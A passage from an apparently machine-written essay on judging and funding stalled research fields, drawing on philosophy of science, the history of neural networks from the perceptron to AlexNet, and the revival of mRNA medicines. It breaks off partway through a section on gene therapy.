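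A stagnant programme is hard to recognise at the time, mainly because of the third criterion. Physicists can calculate the shortfall in energy, but this shows only that the theories are untestable for now. The theories could also be wrong. Branahl accepts that dark matter, one of the puzzles they address, may require a new theory of gravity instead of a new particle. Two other puzzles may need no explanation. He therefore limits his diagnosis to some branches of the programme and treats it as provisional, since only later history may confirm it.

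The fourth criterion is circular for a funder. Branahl's signs of value include generous funding and a large number of researchers, so a funder's past grants would count as a reason to make new ones. He later adds that a stagnant programme may also be getting unfairly little attention. If both popularity and neglect can count in a programme's favour, the criterion rules out very few programmes.

Even a correct diagnosis may not settle what to fund. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that building larger colliders without concrete predictions to test is a waste of time. Branahl answers that one of the existing theories that nobody can test may be correct. Both could be right. A funder could keep a few theorists at work on such theories and still refuse to pay for a collider that has no prospect of testing them.

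### Believing a theory and working on it

A scientist can doubt a theory and still have good reason to work on it. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as the best one available, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. He judged theories by the problems they solve, and in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems* he applied this standard to whole research traditions, his term for something close to research programmes. According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, both the number and the importance of the problems count.

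Laudan advised accepting the tradition that has solved the most problems so far, but he also thought it rational to pursue one that is progressing faster than its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990) set out and criticised this second rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Suppose an old tradition has solved 100 equally important problems and solves one more each year, while a new one has solved 10 and solves five more each year. A scientist could rely on the old tradition for now and still build a career on the new one, which would overtake it in the twenty-third year.

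This rule protects young fields better than stalled ones, because a stalled field's rate of progress is close to zero even if a second rise is about to begin. The rule doesn't forbid work on such a field, since it gives a sufficient reason for pursuing a tradition, not a necessary one. Another reason can be that success would be worth a lot compared with the cost of looking for it. Mountain rescuers who think there is only a 10% chance that a missing walker is in a particular valley may still send two people to search it. Similarly, a funder can conclude from a poor record that a field is probably exhausted and still pay a few people to continue.

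### Dividing the work

The rescuers would be foolish to send everyone to the same place. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called the scientific version of this problem the division of cognitive labour. In an invented example, ten researchers choose between a leading approach and a stalled one:

| Researchers on the leading approach | Chance that it succeeds | Researchers on the stalled approach | Chance that it succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
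|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 9 | 59% | 1 | 8% | 62% |
| 8 | 58% | 2 | 14% | 64% |
| 7 | 56% | 3 | 17% | 63% |

If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the community does best when two of its ten researchers work on the stalled approach. But if each researcher joins the approach more likely to succeed, nobody will work on the stalled one.

Kitcher argued that ambition can help here. Suppose that when an approach succeeds, one of its researchers becomes famous, and each has an equal chance. A researcher who is one of ten on the leading approach has a 6% chance of fame, and would raise it to 8% by moving alone to the stalled approach. A second researcher also gains by moving, with a 7% chance instead of 6.6%. A third would have less than a 6% chance after moving, and so does better to stay. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science*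 (2013), Kitcher concluded that fame-seekers may do more successful science than pure truth-seekers. Ambition can have this effect only while the stalled field still has jobs to offer.

A community can also abandon a good option because its members share results too quickly. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) models scientists who choose between two methods without knowing how often each succeeds. They start with different opinions. In each round, every scientist tries the method they currently think is better and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates their opinions by Bayes' rule. If everyone comes to think the better method is worse, nobody tries it again, and no new evidence can correct the mistake.

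For example, suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. In a trial of ten patients, there is a 17% chance that the new treatment cures four or fewer and so looks worse than the old one. If ten doctors without strong opinions all hear about such a result at once, they may all give up the new treatment. If each doctor first runs a separate trial of ten patients, there is only about a 2% chance that the new treatment cures fewer than half of the hundred patients.

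Zollman found that groups with fewer connections between members took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method. Stubborn initial opinions could also keep both methods in use. But when he combined stubbornness with limited communication, the disagreement never ended and the group failed to reach the truth. Diversity therefore helped only if it was temporary. His historical example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most doctors dropped it after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria, and researchers revived it in the 1980s.

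*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that having fewer connections benefits a simulated community only in a small range of cases where learning is difficult, such as small groups running small trials of two nearly equal methods. Real communities rarely know whether they are in such a case, so the result is a poor reason for scientists to withhold findings. The broader conclusion, that communities benefit from keeping several options open for a time, has held up better across different models.

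*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that measures to preserve diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works. One of the more promising measures it discusses is having funding bodies coordinate research topics. A funder can pay a few people to continue with an unpopular approach while everyone keeps sharing their results, which avoids the main drawback of limiting communication.

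### What it costs to keep a field alive

Keeping five people on a stalled field for ten years costs 50 person-years of work that they could have done elsewhere. If the field revives, their knowledge, tools and students will give it a head start over a revival that begins from nothing. If *p* is the chance of a revival and *V* is the value of this head start in person-years, keeping the team pays when

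$$pV > 50$$

At a 10% chance of revival, the head start must therefore be worth more than 500 person-years. At 2% it must be worth more than 2,500, and at 30%, more than about 167.

The head start may be worth much less than the revival. Suppose a revival with a prepared team would be worth 5,000 person-years. If newcomers starting from nothing could achieve 95% of this, the head start is worth only 250 person-years and the team is not worth keeping. If they could achieve only 80%, the head start is worth 1,000, and the expected gain of 100 person-years is twice the effort needed to keep the team. Prout's theory was probably closer to the first case, since the researchers who revived it came from another field and owed little to his followers' measurements.

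The calculation so far assumes that the team does not affect the chance of a revival. Suppose instead that keeping the team raises the chance from 8% to 10%, and that newcomers could achieve 95% of the full value. The expected value is then 500 person-years with the team and 380 without it. The gain of 120 is well above what keeping the team requires, although the head start alone would not have justified keeping it. A funder should therefore ask whether the missing tool is more likely to come from inside the field, as the stable version of GLP-1 did, or from outside, as the answer to Prout's puzzle did.

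The same calculation partly answers Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer. After ten years without a revival, the first 50 person-years cannot be recovered. If Bayes' rule now gives a 5% chance of a revival in the next decade, another 50 person-years are justified only if the head start is worth more than 1,000 person-years. If it were worth 600, the field would deserve support for the first decade but not the second. If it were worth 5,000, support would make sense until the chance fell below 1%. The time limit therefore varies between fields with the value of the head start.

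The optimist and the pessimist would still disagree about the chance of a revival, but a smaller team would put less work at risk. One person working for ten years uses 10 person-years, which is worthwhile at a 10% chance of revival if the head start is worth more than 100 person-years. One person can't preserve everything that five could, but may be able to keep the main methods in use and teach them to a few students. Neural network research also depended on a few small groups during its long stall.

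## Neural networks from 1958 to 2012

Those groups worked with descendants of the perceptron, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Over the next half-century, neural network research stalled twice, in the mid-1960s and again around 2000. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people who lived through the first stall, so we know a good deal about what they believed at the time.

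### The perceptron

A perceptron answers yes (1) or no (0), depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *θ*:

$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > \theta, \quad \text{otherwise } y = 0$$

Nobody has to choose the weights by hand. The perceptron starts with arbitrary ones and receives examples together with the correct answer *t*. When it answers correctly, nothing changes. When it is wrong, a simple rule adjusts every weight and the threshold:

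$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (t - y)\,x_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - (t - y)$$

The "and" function, for example, is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If *w₁*, *w₂* and *θ* start at zero and the examples come repeatedly in the order (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0), the rule makes 12 corrections and stops at *w₁* = 1, *w₂* = 2 and *θ* = 2, which give the right answer for all four. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights can do a task, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said he did not believe this at first.

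Rosenblatt's team then built the Mark I. *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the machine as having a crude camera with 400 light sensors, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Only that layer of connections learned, and the wiring between it and the camera was fixed.

The US Navy funded Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron and announced it at a press conference in July 1958, before the machine had been built. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on a $2 million IBM computer and showed it squares on the left or right of a field, and it identified the correct side 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious. But the perceptron measured similarity by how much two shapes overlapped on its sensors, so, as Olazaran points out, it could not have distinguished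 squares from triangles in random positions.

In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems. The two he called most baffling were separating a figure from its background and recognising relations such as "inside" or "to the left of". Two others concerned training networks with more than one adjustable layer.

### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single perceptron would need weights that satisfy four conditions:

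- Inputs (0,0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- Inputs (1,0) must give 1, so *w₁* > *θ*.
- Inputs (0,1) must give 1, so *w₂* > *θ*.
- Inputs (1,1) must give 0, so *w₁* + *w₂* ≤ *θ*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w₁* + *w₂* > *θ*, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore, no amount of training will find weights that work.

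A second layer solves the problem. One unit, A, fires when *x₁* + *x₂* > 0.5, and another, B, fires when *x₁* + *x₂* > 1.5. The output unit fires when A − B > 0.5.

| Inputs | A (at least one) | B (both) | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Units such as A and B, which lie between the inputs and the output, are called hidden units. In this example, a person chose their weights. The perceptron rule cannot set them, because it needs the correct answer for each unit it adjusts, and the examples give the correct answer only for the output.

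A single perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, and the share of functions it can compute shrinks as inputs are added: 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. The engineer J. K. Hawkins described this limitation in a 1961 review, using exclusive-or as his example, eight years before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, the book that supposedly revealed it. He added that several layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate ones.

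### What Minsky and Papert proved

That book was *Perceptrons* (1969), by Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert. They studied a machine more general than Rosenblatt's. Its final unit added up weighted signals from many detectors, each of which could compute anything from a limited number of points in the picture. They defined the order of the perceptron as the largest number of points that any detector needed.

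One of their theorems concerns parity, or whether the number of black points is odd. With two points this is exclusive-or. They proved that computing parity for *n* points requires at least one detector that covers all *n*. Suppose that detectors of at most *k* points each could compute it. Parity doesn't depend on where the black points are, so we can average the weighted total over every rearrangement of the points and still get the right answer. The average depends only on the number of black points, *m*, and it is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. But it has to be on one side of the threshold when *m* is 0, on the other when *m* is 1, back again when *m* is 2, and so on up to *n*. A polynomial that crosses a level *n* times has degree at least *n*, so *k* can't be smaller than *n*.

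They proved a similar limit for connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. One example has three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both strokes join the same pair, the third line is left separate. The figure is in one piece only if the two ends differ, which is exclusive-or again. If each detector covers a small area, none covers both ends, and the final unit must again meet the same four incompatible conditions. Larger detectors help only up to a certain picture size, since no fixed order is enough for pictures of every size.

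These limits apply to machines with one trainable layer and restricted detectors. Minsky and Papert proved no such limits for networks with several trainable layers. Their intuitive judgement was that the extension to these networks would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. According to Liu's *reading perceptron book*, chapters 0 to 10 of Minsky and Papert's book cover what perceptrons can represent, and only chapters 11 and 12 cover how they learn.

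Many readers drew much broader conclusions from Minsky and Papert's theorems than the theorems supported. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a textbook chapter, compares the theorems with these conclusions. In 1969 there was no known learning algorithm for networks with several layers, and readers took this to mean that none existed. They also took the limit on connectedness to mean that neural networks were useless for vision. According to the chapter, this misreading set the field back by more than a decade. That overstates the book's effect, because the main research groups had already begun to leave the field.

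### Why the first groups left

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had its own learning rule for a single layer, the LMS algorithm, which reduced the squared error step by step. The group also wanted a rule for two layers, but Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". They could train the first layer if they fixed the second, and they had a procedure for training both that worked in some small experiments but was not reliable.

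The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had the same trouble training more than one layer in its Minos machines. "Everybody was aware of that problem," said Charles Rosen, who led the group. By the mid-1960s the group's money was running out too, and Rosen recalled that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". In 1966 the group started building a robot, Shakey, using the rival methods of symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members the programming language they needed.

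Widrow's departure is harder to classify, because the single layer had disappointed people as a model of vision but was very good at cleaning up signals. After leaving, he applied the LMS algorithm to antennas that learned to ignore jamming. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used similar filters to cancel echoes on long-distance calls and in telephone modems, where the filters let a line carry four times as much data. By the time of the interviews, Widrow thought LMS was probably the most widely used algorithm of its kind. Anyone who counted only papers on neural networks would have missed these uses.

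Competition for funding intensified the dispute with symbolic AI. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been "trying to get money to build bigger machines" without seeming to get anywhere, and that this was when he and Papert began working out what such machines could do. Papert later admitted that he had felt some hostility and had wanted to stop funds and effort from being wasted. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) told the story as an ironic fairy tale in which two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, compete for the treasure of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency. The artificial sister sends Minsky and Papert to kill the natural one.

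Olazaran argues that a scientific debate can always continue in principle, so the winners' technical superiority can't explain why it ended. In his view, it ends when one side has gathered more allies and resources than the other can match, and afterwards the outcome looks obvious. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) uses the same argument to explain the reputation of *Perceptrons*. In the "official history", a proof showed that neural networks had to be abandoned. On Olazaran's account, this history arose from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution and also helped to justify it.

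Rivalry explains the book's reputation better than it explains why researchers left the field. Widrow, who was no ally of Minsky's, left because he had failed at the problem he cared about most, training networks with several layers, and was succeeding at another. Nils Nilsson, a leading member of the SRI group, gives the same reason in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*. Rivalry may still have decided what happened next. A new student who wanted to work on the training problem in 1970 would have found few supervisors, little money and a widespread belief that the question was closed. Rosenblatt, who had continued to work on perceptrons, drowned in a boating accident in 1971.

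### AI kept growing in the 1970s

Popular histories often treat this episode as part of a general "AI winter" in the 1970s, which they usually blame on a report by the mathematician James Lighthill that the British Science Research Council published in 1973. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. The council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported practical automation and the study of the brain, and opposed only the ambition to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. It is unclear whether his attack had much effect abroad. In the United States, Congress restricted military research money the same year for separate reasons.

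Haigh also measured the field's size by membership in the special interest group for AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter. This growth rules out a general departure from AI, but membership doesn't measure results, and the elite laboratories that depended on military contracts may well have suffered.

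The real slump in AI came later, and Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) traces it to the collapse of a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

Neural network research first stalled in the 1970s, while AI was growing rapidly as a symbolic field, so a general loss of interest in AI can't have caused the stall. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely adopted of the decade, never mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich gave them two sentences in her 1983 textbook, writing that programs starting from a random network had met with no success. A funder who consulted the leading AI textbooks would have concluded that the subject no longer existed, but work continued in engineering schools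 and psychology departments, often under the name of pattern recognition.

### Backpropagation

The missing method turned out to need a small change to the units themselves. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Anywhere else, a slight change in a weight makes no difference to the output, so there is nothing to show whether the change was an improvement. If the jump is replaced by a smooth S-shaped curve, every small change in a weight has some small effect on the error, and calculus gives its size. Backpropagation computes these effects for all the weights at once:

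1. Run an example through the network and record the output of every unit.
2. Compare the final output with the target *t*. For an output unit, the error signal *δ* is the difference, *t* − *y*, multiplied by the slope of the unit's curve at that point.
3. Work backwards. Each hidden unit's signal is the sum of the signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and the whole multiplied by the slope of its own curve:

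$$\delta_j = f'(s_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

4. Change each weight by a small multiple of the activity it carries times the error signal of the unit it leads to.

Here is one step with a single hidden unit. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0, so the hidden unit's output is 0.5, the middle of its curve, where the slope is 0.25. The second weight is 1 and the output unit passes on its total, so the network's output is 0.5. The target is 1, so the error signal at the output is 0.5, and the error signal at the hidden unit is 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the multiple in step 4 is 1, the second weight rises by 0.25 and the first by 0.125. On the next run the output is 0.66, and the squared error has fallen by more than half.

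The backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass. Without it, a researcher could measure each weight's effect by changing that weight slightly and rerunning the network, but a network with 20,000 weights would need 20,000 extra runs for every training step.

The mathematics of backpropagation was available long before anyone used it to train neural networks. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, calls it a slight generalisation of a method that control engineers knew well in the 1950s. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation in his 1970 master's thesis, without neural networks in mind. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, applied it to them around 1971 and then spent about ten years trying to publish it.

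*Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) collects Werbos's memories of that decade. Minsky told him that everybody knew real neurons produced only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe a model in which they produced anything else. Werbos's committee thought a simplified version was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He lost his funding for a time and lived on soybean and chicken-neck soup.

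Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival, also resisted backpropagation for several years. He thought it would get stuck at mediocre solutions, and he preferred a more elegant kind of network of his own. When he finally tried backpropagation, he gave the network eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and trained it to copy whichever input was on. He expected the three hidden units to settle into the eight possible on-off codes. They didn't, and he decided the method was not much good. Then he looked at the error, which was zero. This was a brief benchmark mismatch, because he had judged the network by a property it didn't need in order to succeed.

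In 1986 Hinton, the psychologist David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the method in *Nature*. One of their networks learned to detect whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical, which a single-layer network cannot do. It used only two hidden units, and training determined what they computed. Interest returned quickly. Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue because they felt that history was repeating itself. They argued that researchers had tried the new method on small problems, and they were right that there was no proof it would work on large ones.

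### The second stall

Backpropagation soon had a practical success. From the mid-1980s Bell Laboratories trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR put the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories and AT&T published a comparison of methods on 10,000 test digits. Their best network misread 0.7%, against 0.8% for the best support vector machine, a newer method with a tidier mathematical theory.

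This result could support almost any view of the field. Neural networks had won by only about ten digits in ten thousand, and with error rates already under 1%, a better method had little room to show an improvement. Anyone who preferred the simpler theory could choose it with no noticeable loss of accuracy, and many did. Haigh reports that the flurry of interest in the mid-1990s died down and that networks remained marginal until the 2010s. The standard AI textbook of the period devoted one of its 27 chapters to them.

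Some groups kept working on neural networks, including Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's in New York, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano. They developed new kinds of network and ways of training them. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer applying networks to speech recognition at Microsoft, and within months they matched a system the company had been developing for over a decade. The approach had been improving for years with few people watching, so the field would still have looked stalled in 2008 by the usual measures of attention.

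### The 2012 result

A competition called ImageNet changed most people's minds. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as particular breeds of dog, and could make five guesses at each. The winning error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, while the second-best entry's was 26.2%. The winning error rate had fallen by more than ten percentage points in one year, after falling by about two the year before.

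AlexNet differed from the earlier cheque readers in its training data, size and hardware. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, 20 times the 60,000 digits used in the 1998 comparison. It had about 60 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known digit network. It trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, which are chips made for video games that are also good at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

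The algorithms had changed less. Backpropagation was 26 years old, and the layers that scan an image for the same small pattern in every position came from LeCun's work of the late 1980s. Newer techniques also helped. The units had a simpler response curve, which kept error signals from fading as they passed back through many layers. During training, the network switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each step, so that it relied less on memorised details. Nobody has established exactly how much each advance contributed. The team reported that their results had improved as they made the network larger, and that they expected further gains from faster graphics cards and bigger datasets alone, which suggests they saw computing power and data as the main limits.

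The graphics cards and the photographs came largely from outside neural network research. Computer gamers paid for the development of the cards, and computer vision researchers assembled the photographs. Doubling the budgets of the neural network groups in 2000 would have produced neither. But both were available to everyone in 2012, and one of the groups that had stayed with neural networks was ready to use them.

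### Could the revival have come earlier?

Whether more money for neural networks in 1970 would have helped depends on what it would have paid for, though people usually conclude from this history that funders abandoned a good idea too soon.

Funding the bigger perceptrons Minsky objected to would probably have been a waste, because the theorems on parity and connectedness hold for a single trainable layer of any size. Funding a search for a way to train multilayer networks would have made more sense, since the method could be worked out with pencil and paper in a few pages of calculus. But three well-funded groups had already searched for years and failed. In the early 1970s, Werbos lacked a supervisor and a living allowance. A few thousand dollars a year and one sympathetic reader might have brought publication of his method forward by most of a decade, but funders with a budget for neural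 networks would not have known to support him.

Liu doubts that researchers could have done much with backpropagation in 1970, even if everyone had known about it. Minsky later told Olazaran that computers were perhaps too slow and expensive for it at the time. But Liu has argued elsewhere that networks like the successful ones of the 1990s, with around 20,000 weights, were already affordable in 1970. Liu's example is TD-Gammon, a network that learned to play backgammon in the early 1990s. Its training took about 20 trillion arithmetic operations, which Liu estimated $10,000 of 1970 hardware could do in a day.

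That price is much too low. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of the time, cost about $5 million and in practice performed about 10 million operations a second, so the run would have taken 23 days. If we spread the purchase price over five years, a single run comes to about $63,000. A rich laboratory could have paid that once, but research takes many runs, most of which go wrong. Hinton's group could not have developed AlexNet by trial and error at that price.

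Liu also suggested special hardware. SRI's Minos II already stored its weights in magnetic cores in 1962. A machine that could update 10,000 such weights 10,000 times a second would finish TD-Gammon's training in just over two days. But special hardware risked being obsolete by the time it was finished. Rosenblatt's last large project, Tobermory, was a room-sized speech recogniser with 12,000 weights in magnetic cores. It took from 1961 to 1967 to build, and by then ordinary computers could simulate a network faster than Tobermory could run one.

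Expensive hardware put neural networks at a disadvantage to ordinary programs. A network uses all its weights for every answer, so they must all sit in fast, expensive memory. An ordinary program repeats a few instructions on a small circuit and can leave its data on cheap tape until it needs them. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had only 2,300 transistors and could run any program that fitted in its memory. For most jobs that someone would have paid for in the 1970s, including reading printed text, an ordinary program was better value. Commercial buyers would therefore have had little reason to support neural networks until hardware became much cheaper.

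These figures suggest that the results of 1986 could have come ten or fifteen years sooner, though at greater expense, but that the result of 2012 could not have. If the two graphics cards ran at a third of their top speed, AlexNet's training took nearly 500 quadrillion operations, which would have taken the CDC 7600 about 1,500 years. Liu remarks that Ted Hoff, who invented the LMS algorithm with Widrow, was right to leave neural networks for Intel, where he helped to create the microprocessor. Hoff may have helped the field more through that work than he could have by staying in it.

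### Judging the field in 1969 and in 2000

An observer at the time had to judge both stalls from the evidence in this table, without the hindsight that makes a missing tool look like the obvious cause.

| Explanation | Evidence available in 1969 | Evidence available in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Proofs of limits for one trainable layer, and an intuition about several; each small gain was costing SRI more | Digit errors below 1%; a rival method nearly as good |
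| Hype correction | Press predictions had failed, but results had slowed as well | Interest had fallen since the mid-1990s, while banks went on using the cheque readers |
| Missing tool | Hand-set networks with two layers worked; nobody could train them | Training was slow enough for Bell Laboratories to have designed special chips; nobody knew how much computing would be enough |
| Benchmark mismatch | Poor results in vision, excellent ones in antennas and modems | Tests too small and too easy to favour a method that improves with more data |

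Whether the approach was exhausted in 1969 depends on how broadly we define it. Perceptrons with one trainable layer were close to saturation as a way of recognising shapes, and Minsky and Papert had come about as close to proving this as an empirical field allows. For networks with several layers, the lack of progress is better explained by a missing tool, an efficient training rule. Researchers had known what was missing since at least 1961. They also knew that useful weights existed, because anyone could write down weights that computed exclusive-or. The GLP-1 researchers were in the same position, except that chemists had good reason to think a more stable molecule was possible, while nobody in 1969 could show that an efficient training rule was.

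Rosenblatt, Widrow and SRI all failed to train several layers, but their failures were weaker evidence than they seemed because they were not independent. All three used units that jumped between two values, and Widrow later said that backpropagation could not have worked with such units. A careful outsider could have noticed this shared assumption without knowing that it caused the trouble, and could have paid one student to try other units. The convention was strong, as Werbos found out, but it came from ideas about neurons, not from a limit on what computers could calculate.

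The evidence in 2000 was more evenly balanced, and I doubt that anyone could have predicted AlexNet from it.

The networks worked and had paying customers, so the old criticism that they could not learn anything difficult no longer held. But a simpler method did nearly as well on the best-known test, and a funder who insisted on strong baselines could reasonably choose it.

Researchers could have seen from the 1998 figures alone that a test on which every good method scores above 99% can't show which method has more room to improve. They could have compared the methods better on a harder collection of images, with many more examples and categories. If a network's error had kept falling as the data and the network grew, while its rivals' error levelled off, the case for saturation would have been much weaker. But such a collection was expensive to make, and the first ImageNet competition took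 place only in 2010.

The missing tool was now computing power, whose arrival was also easier to predict than that of the tool missing in 1969. Computing had been getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Supporters of neural networks could therefore expect ten or a hundred times as much of it within a known number of years, without asking anyone to pay for it, but they did not know whether a hundred times would be enough. This gave funders a reason to support a few small groups and repeat the same experiments every few years on the latest machines, which would cost far less than a large programme.

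## Fields that revived and fields that did not

Neural networks recovered from both of their stalls, but one field isn't enough to tell which early signs to trust, so this section adds four others for comparison. Gene therapy and messenger RNA medicines revived after long disappointments. Cold fusion and expert systems did not, although expert systems had more lasting influence than their reputation suggests.

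### Messenger RNA

Cells copy a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein. If doctors could give patients the right mRNA, the patients' own cells would make the medicine. Oliveira, Sodré and colleagues (2026), in *mRNA-based therapies*, trace the first success to 1978, when researchers used small bubbles of fat to carry mRNA into human cells, which then made the protein it encoded. In 1992 a team injected mRNA for the hormone vasopressin into the brains of rats that could not produce it. Their symptoms went away within hours, and the benefit lasted up to five days. A year later, mRNA for an influenza protein gave mice the kind of immune response a vaccine needs.

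These results attracted little investment. According to *Influenza Viruses*, a review of mRNA vaccines, people worried that mRNA was unstable, provoked severe immune reactions, and could not be delivered efficiently inside the body. The biochemist Katalin Karikó worked on mRNA treatments at the University of Pennsylvania through the early 1990s and had difficulty convincing funders that her project mattered (Nobel Assembly, 2023).

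An observer in 2000 could have known that the basic effect was real, since cells and animals had made the intended proteins in repeated experiments. The observer could also have listed the obstacles, but could not have known whether anyone would overcome them. For example, the immune reaction might have been an unavoidable response to any RNA from outside the body.

Immune cells reacted strongly to RNA made in the laboratory, but hardly at all to some kinds of natural RNA. Karikó noticed that one of the kinds that caused little reaction carried many chemically modified building blocks, according to *Innovation in the 21st century*, an account of her work. Biologists had known about such modifications since the 1950s. For *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (2005), Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues therefore made RNA with modified building blocks and added it to human immune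 cells. The more modifications the RNA contained, the weaker the reaction. Changing 14 to 29 of the 1,571 building blocks in one molecule cut an inflammatory signal by half. Karikó and her colleague Drew Weissman later showed that modified mRNA also produced more protein.

The solution to the delivery problem came largely from researchers in a neighbouring field, who were developing drugs made of short pieces of RNA that switch genes off. They wrapped the RNA in lipid nanoparticles, tiny particles of fat. When a cell swallows a particle, the particle ends up in an acidic compartment. *Evolution of siRNA Therapeutics* explains that the acid gives some of the fats a positive charge, which makes them fuse with the compartment's wall and release the RNA into the cell. US regulators approved the first drug of this type in 2018, two years before the COVID-19 vaccines used the same technology.

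*Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in about 43,000 people. Eight people in the vaccinated group fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in a placebo group of the same size, which gives an efficacy of 95%. *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2021) reports an efficacy of 94% for Moderna's vaccine. Both vaccines used modified mRNA in lipid nanoparticles.

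The German company CureVac used unmodified mRNA. Some researchers had argued that this would suit a vaccine better, because the RNA's irritating effect would strengthen the immune response. Evidence from animals was mixed too. *mRNA as novel technology for passive immunotherapy* cites one study that found no benefit from the best-known modification. In the trial by Kremsner, Ahuad Guerrero and colleagues, in *Efficacy and safety of the CVnCoV SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine candidate*, there were 83 cases in 1,735 person-years of observation among vaccinated people and 145 in 1,570 among the rest:

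$$\text{efficacy} = 1 - \frac{83/1735}{145/1570} \approx 48\%$$

Morais, Adachi and Yu (2021), in *The Critical Contribution of Pseudouridine to mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines*, point out that CureVac's vaccine had the same lipid nanoparticle as Pfizer's, and suggest that the missing modification explains the gap in efficacy. But the trials differed in other ways, including the dose, which was 12 micrograms for CureVac and 30 for Pfizer. CureVac blamed new variants of the virus, and New Atlas' *Once-promising mRNA COVID-19 vaccine disappoints with final trial data* reports that the original strain caused only 3% of the cases in its trial. The dose may not be a separate explanation from the missing modification, because 27% of the people monitored for side effects had a severe reaction even to 12 micrograms, so there was little room to raise it. The laboratory experiments are still better evidence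 for the modification than the comparison between vaccines.

The revival has also been narrower than the original promise. The 1992 rat experiment aimed to replace a missing protein, and treatments of this kind were still in early trials in 2026. Oliveira and colleagues report that Moderna withdrew one such trial before enrolling any patients, most likely for business reasons.

### Gene therapy

Gene therapy gives a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene, usually using a virus altered to carry it. Trials began around 1990, and *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* describes predictions that gene therapy would be treating single-gene diseases in less than a decade. One of the first patients was a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. Her corrected cells used the new gene, but, according to *Progresses towards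 safe and efficient gene therapy vectors*, she still had to take the usual medication, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped her.

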